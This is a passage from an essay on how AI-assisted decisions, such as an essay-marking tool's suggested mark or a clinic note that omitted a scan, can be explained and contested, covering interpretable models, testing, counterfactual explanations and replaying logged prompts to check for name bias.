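Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, such as a table of ages and offences. It is harder to apply in schools, because a history essay doesn't come as a table with a column for whether it weighs the opposing view. According to Williamson, research on automated essay scoring has mostly dealt with pieces of about 300 words and scored the writing rather than the content. Rudin accepts that some field might need a black box, but has never come across a field that does. The milder proposal would help to settle whether essay scoring needs one, and Williamson notes that black-box scoring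 doesn't always beat other automated marking.

A duty to explain would be easier to meet in the clinic. If radiologists entered recommended follow-ups in a coded field, a simple rule could list every recommendation that nobody had acted on. A doctor could read the rule, and an investigator could work out exactly why it had failed. The language model could still draft the rest of the note.

#### An interpretable language model

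Developers are also trying to make language models themselves more readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. Before it produces a token, its internal activity passes through a layer of concepts, and the score for each possible token is a sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

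An engineer can see exactly how much each concept contributed to Steerling-8B's text, and can reduce a concept's contribution to see whether the text changes. The model still came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

However, many of the concepts have no names. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* counts 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match its activity to labels could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts don't cause its decisions. Because the score is a sum, each concept's number does contribute to it, but the label may not describe what the number stands for. As with other concept bottleneck models, the sum also explains only the last step, not why a particular concept was active.

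### Relying on tests instead of explanations

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't fully explain how lithium works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) uses such cases to argue that opaque decisions are common in medicine. When causes are only partly understood, showing that a treatment works can matter more than explaining how.

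In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current AI explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models thoroughly, both where they were developed and elsewhere. Explanations can also do harm. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 review, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

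A hospital choosing between a well-tested model that gives no explanations and a poorly tested one that gives fluent explanations should pick the well-tested one.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when one patient objects. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why this patient should take it by citing the diagnosis, the trial results, and how closely the patient resembles the trial participants. An essay-marking model's track record gives the teacher no comparable reason why this essay deserves 4 out of 8 for argument. A provider can also change a model after the hospital has tested it, whereas a drug stays the same.

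Suppose, for illustration, that tests show the clinic's assistant includes 97% of outstanding recommendations. That might be a good reason to use it, but from that figure the patient whose scan it omitted learns only that the clinic took a reasonable risk. An explanation might not satisfy the patient either. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

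The student is better placed than the patient, because the school can test the tool and also have the work marked again, while the clinic can't give the patient back the fourteen months. A second examiner who doesn't see the original mark of 11 can correct an error whatever caused it, and many students would prefer that to an explanation. But the new mark wouldn't show whether the tool had responded to the student's name.

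Testing alone is therefore most defensible when someone can check each output before it takes effect. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations.

### Asking the person who decided

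Another reply is that the student is owed the teacher's reasons, not the model's. The teacher is responsible for the mark and should be able to defend it from the essay and the mark scheme, without the software. This fits the ordinary idea of professional expertise. London quotes the computer scientist William Swartout, who says a justification shows why an action is reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". A teacher who can do that for the mark of 11 has given the student something to contest without anyone needing to look inside the model.

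The teacher's explanation does not meet the duty if the teacher merely agreed with the model. A truthful explanation would then be "the tool suggested 11 and I saw no reason to change it". That is a real reason, but it isn't about the essay, and anyone asking why the essay got 11 would have to go back to the model. Williamson cites a legal argument that when a person approves an AI's decision without challenging it, the AI is still the decision-maker.

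The teacher could read the essay properly now and find good reasons for a mark of 11. The school should record these as reasons for a new decision, with the new date. If it presents them as the reasons for the March decision, the student gets a plausible but false account of how the mark was decided.

Some cases fall in between. A teacher might intend to give 13, see the model's suggested mark of 11, and settle on 12. The teacher's reasons for the 12 could be sincere and sensible and still leave out the model's mark. Having the teacher record a mark and a sentence of reasons before seeing the model's would guard against this.

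There may be no human reason for the missing scan, because the doctor never thought about it and so never decided against it. "I didn't notice that it was missing" may be the full truth. That is more useful to the clinic than a medical argument someone works out later, but it doesn't explain why the draft lacked the scan.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

People often can't say what drove their own decisions. An examiner may believe that an essay lost three marks for a weak argument when bad handwriting, or the excellent essay marked before it, had more influence. Williamson describes a dispute over what follows from this. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a double standard, because human decisions are not much more transparent than a neural network's.

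The comparison with human professionals rebuts the demand that a language model give the complete causal story behind its output. No examiner or doctor has ever met that standard, so either the duty to explain is absurd or it requires less.

The opacity of human reasoning doesn't justify leniency towards AI. The philosopher Maclure objects that this argument treats reasoning as something one person does alone. Institutions know that individuals are biased and inconsistent, and they build procedures to compensate. Exam boards, for example, train examiners on shared scripts and monitor their marking. Using an AI without these procedures doesn't become acceptable because an individual examiner's reasoning is also hard to follow.

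Adams adds that people understand each other's decisions partly through shared social norms. A student who hears that an essay "describes more than it argues" knows roughly what teachers mean and what they usually count as an argument. If a model produces the same sentence, the student can't assume that the same norms produced the mark. A school can also hold a teacher to a stated reason for the next thirty essays, and retrain one who ignores it.

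The model is easier to investigate than a teacher in one respect. A school can hide the name on an essay and have the model mark it again twenty times under nearly the same conditions, but it can't return a teacher to the evening when they first marked it. Adams also sees no obvious reason to prefer an explanation the decision-maker gives us over one we find ourselves. If that is right, the model's inability to report what caused its output matters less than whether outsiders can test it.

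### Saying what would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose explanations built on such tests. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with £45,000. Such a statement should help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and it requires no account of the model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to offer these explanations for both good and bad results, whether or not a person took part in the decision.

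To find one, software looks for an altered case *x′* that is close to the real case *x* but gets the desired result *y′*. It searches for the *x′* that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's result for the altered case, and d measures how much the case has changed. The software raises λ, the weight on reaching the desired result, until the result is close enough. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that detail normally varies between people, so a ten-point change in a test score doesn't automatically count as larger than a one-point change in a grade average.

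"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" describes a method for finding the smallest change to a person's data that would lead to a different prediction. It tests the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. For a white student, a typical result was "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For the two Black students in the example, the smallest change that would give an average predicted score included being white. The method therefore showed that the predictions depended on race, without anyone having to interpret the network's 941 weights.

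The method also produced impossible values at first, such as 0.3 for race, until the researchers allowed only the two values in the data. The problem is harder to avoid with essays, because the smallest edit that raises a mark might be to add a meaningless word. The school would do better to choose edits that a person could understand.

Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that an organisation may need to weigh facts the model never received. A school could also choose which changes to report. Many changes could raise the 11, and the school could truthfully say that 200 more words would have done so without mentioning that a different name would have too. The student should therefore be able to choose which changes the school tests.

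Another danger is that someone simply asks the marking tool what would have changed the mark. The answer would be another self-explanation, and a counterfactual becomes evidence only when someone runs the altered case through the tool.

### Replaying the logged essay

The audit log makes this possible because it holds the exact prompt, the model version and the settings. Suppose the student's name is at the top of the essay, so it was part of the prompt, and the student suspects that it lowered the mark. The school could test this as follows:

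1. Check the stored prompt against its hash.
2. Write down the edit and the number of runs before starting.
3. Run the logged prompt 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the name, with the same version and settings. Alternate between the two, so that a busy server or a sudden update affects both.
4. Log every run and compare the marks.

These results are invented:

| Suggested mark | Unchanged prompt | Name removed |
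|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 runs | 0 runs |
| 11 | 12 runs | 5 runs |
| 12 | 4 runs | 11 runs |
| 13 | 0 runs | 4 runs |
| Average | 11.0 | 11.95 |
| Standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The 20 unchanged runs show how much the mark varies when the prompt stays the same. Without them, a single rerun that gave 12 would mean little, because the original prompt also gives 12 a fifth of the time. Removing the name raised the marks by 0.95 on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.4) and left their spread about the same. If the school repeatedly split all 40 marks into two random groups, fewer than one split in 1,000 would produce a gap this large.

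Wachter and colleagues' wording assumes that a case has a single result. With a language model, the school has to compare two sets of probabilities:

P(mark | prompt) and P(mark | prompt without the name)

The school can tell the student that the tool suggested a mark of 11 or lower in 16 of 20 runs with the student's name and in 5 of 20 without it, but it can't say "without your name, you would have got 12".

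#### What the replay can establish

A result like this is good evidence that removing the name changes this tool's marks for this essay. If Ofqual regulates the qualification, markers must apply the criteria in the same way for every learner. The school would then have to act even if a second examiner also gave the essay 11.

This result doesn't show that this particular name was the problem. The tool might give lower marks to any essay with a name on it, or react to any small edit at the top of the page. The school could check by swapping in several other names and by removing something harmless, such as the date. It should choose these edits in advance too. If it tested 20 edits that had no real effect, at 95% confidence each, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

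A result of no difference would be harder to interpret. If both sets had averaged 11.0 with the same spread, the confidence interval would have run from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the name could still be lowering scores by a quarter of a mark. Wachter and colleagues point out more generally that a counterfactual can show that a decision depended on a protected characteristic such as race, but one that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant.

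Removing the writer's name from an essay doesn't remove every sign of who wrote it. Williamson cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. A tool could infer ethnicity from vocabulary or examples, and the marks with and without the name would then match.

One essay also can't show a pattern across students. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistics are generally better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

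The replay also doesn't show what mark the essay deserves. Only the model's part in the decision can be run again, so the replay can't show what the teacher would have done with a different suggestion. The teacher saw the name too, and might have confirmed a 12 as quickly as the 11, or lowered it.

### When the model version is gone

The student appealed 24 days after the tool suggested the mark, so the school has a reasonable chance of still finding the same version. If the provider has replaced it, the school can test only the new version. A gap between the two sets of marks would then be a reason to investigate the new version, but only weak evidence about the old one. Finding no gap would not clear the old version, because the provider may have fixed the fault since.

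The school can prepare for this by requiring the provider, in its contract, to keep each version available until the deadline for appeals has passed, or by using an open-weight model and storing the files. It could also run the name test on a random sample of essays each term, while that version is in use, and keep the results for use in later appeals. The sample would probably not include the student's own essay.

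Old logs remain useful even when nobody can run the model. The school could compare the marks the old version suggested with marks from examiners who saw neither the names nor the suggestions, and check whether the gap was larger for some groups of students. That might reveal a pattern, but it couldn't show what caused one student's mark of 11.

If the school has no working copy and no earlier tests, it should tell the student that it can't find out whether the name affected the suggestion. It can still ask a second examiner to mark the essay without seeing the name or the 11.
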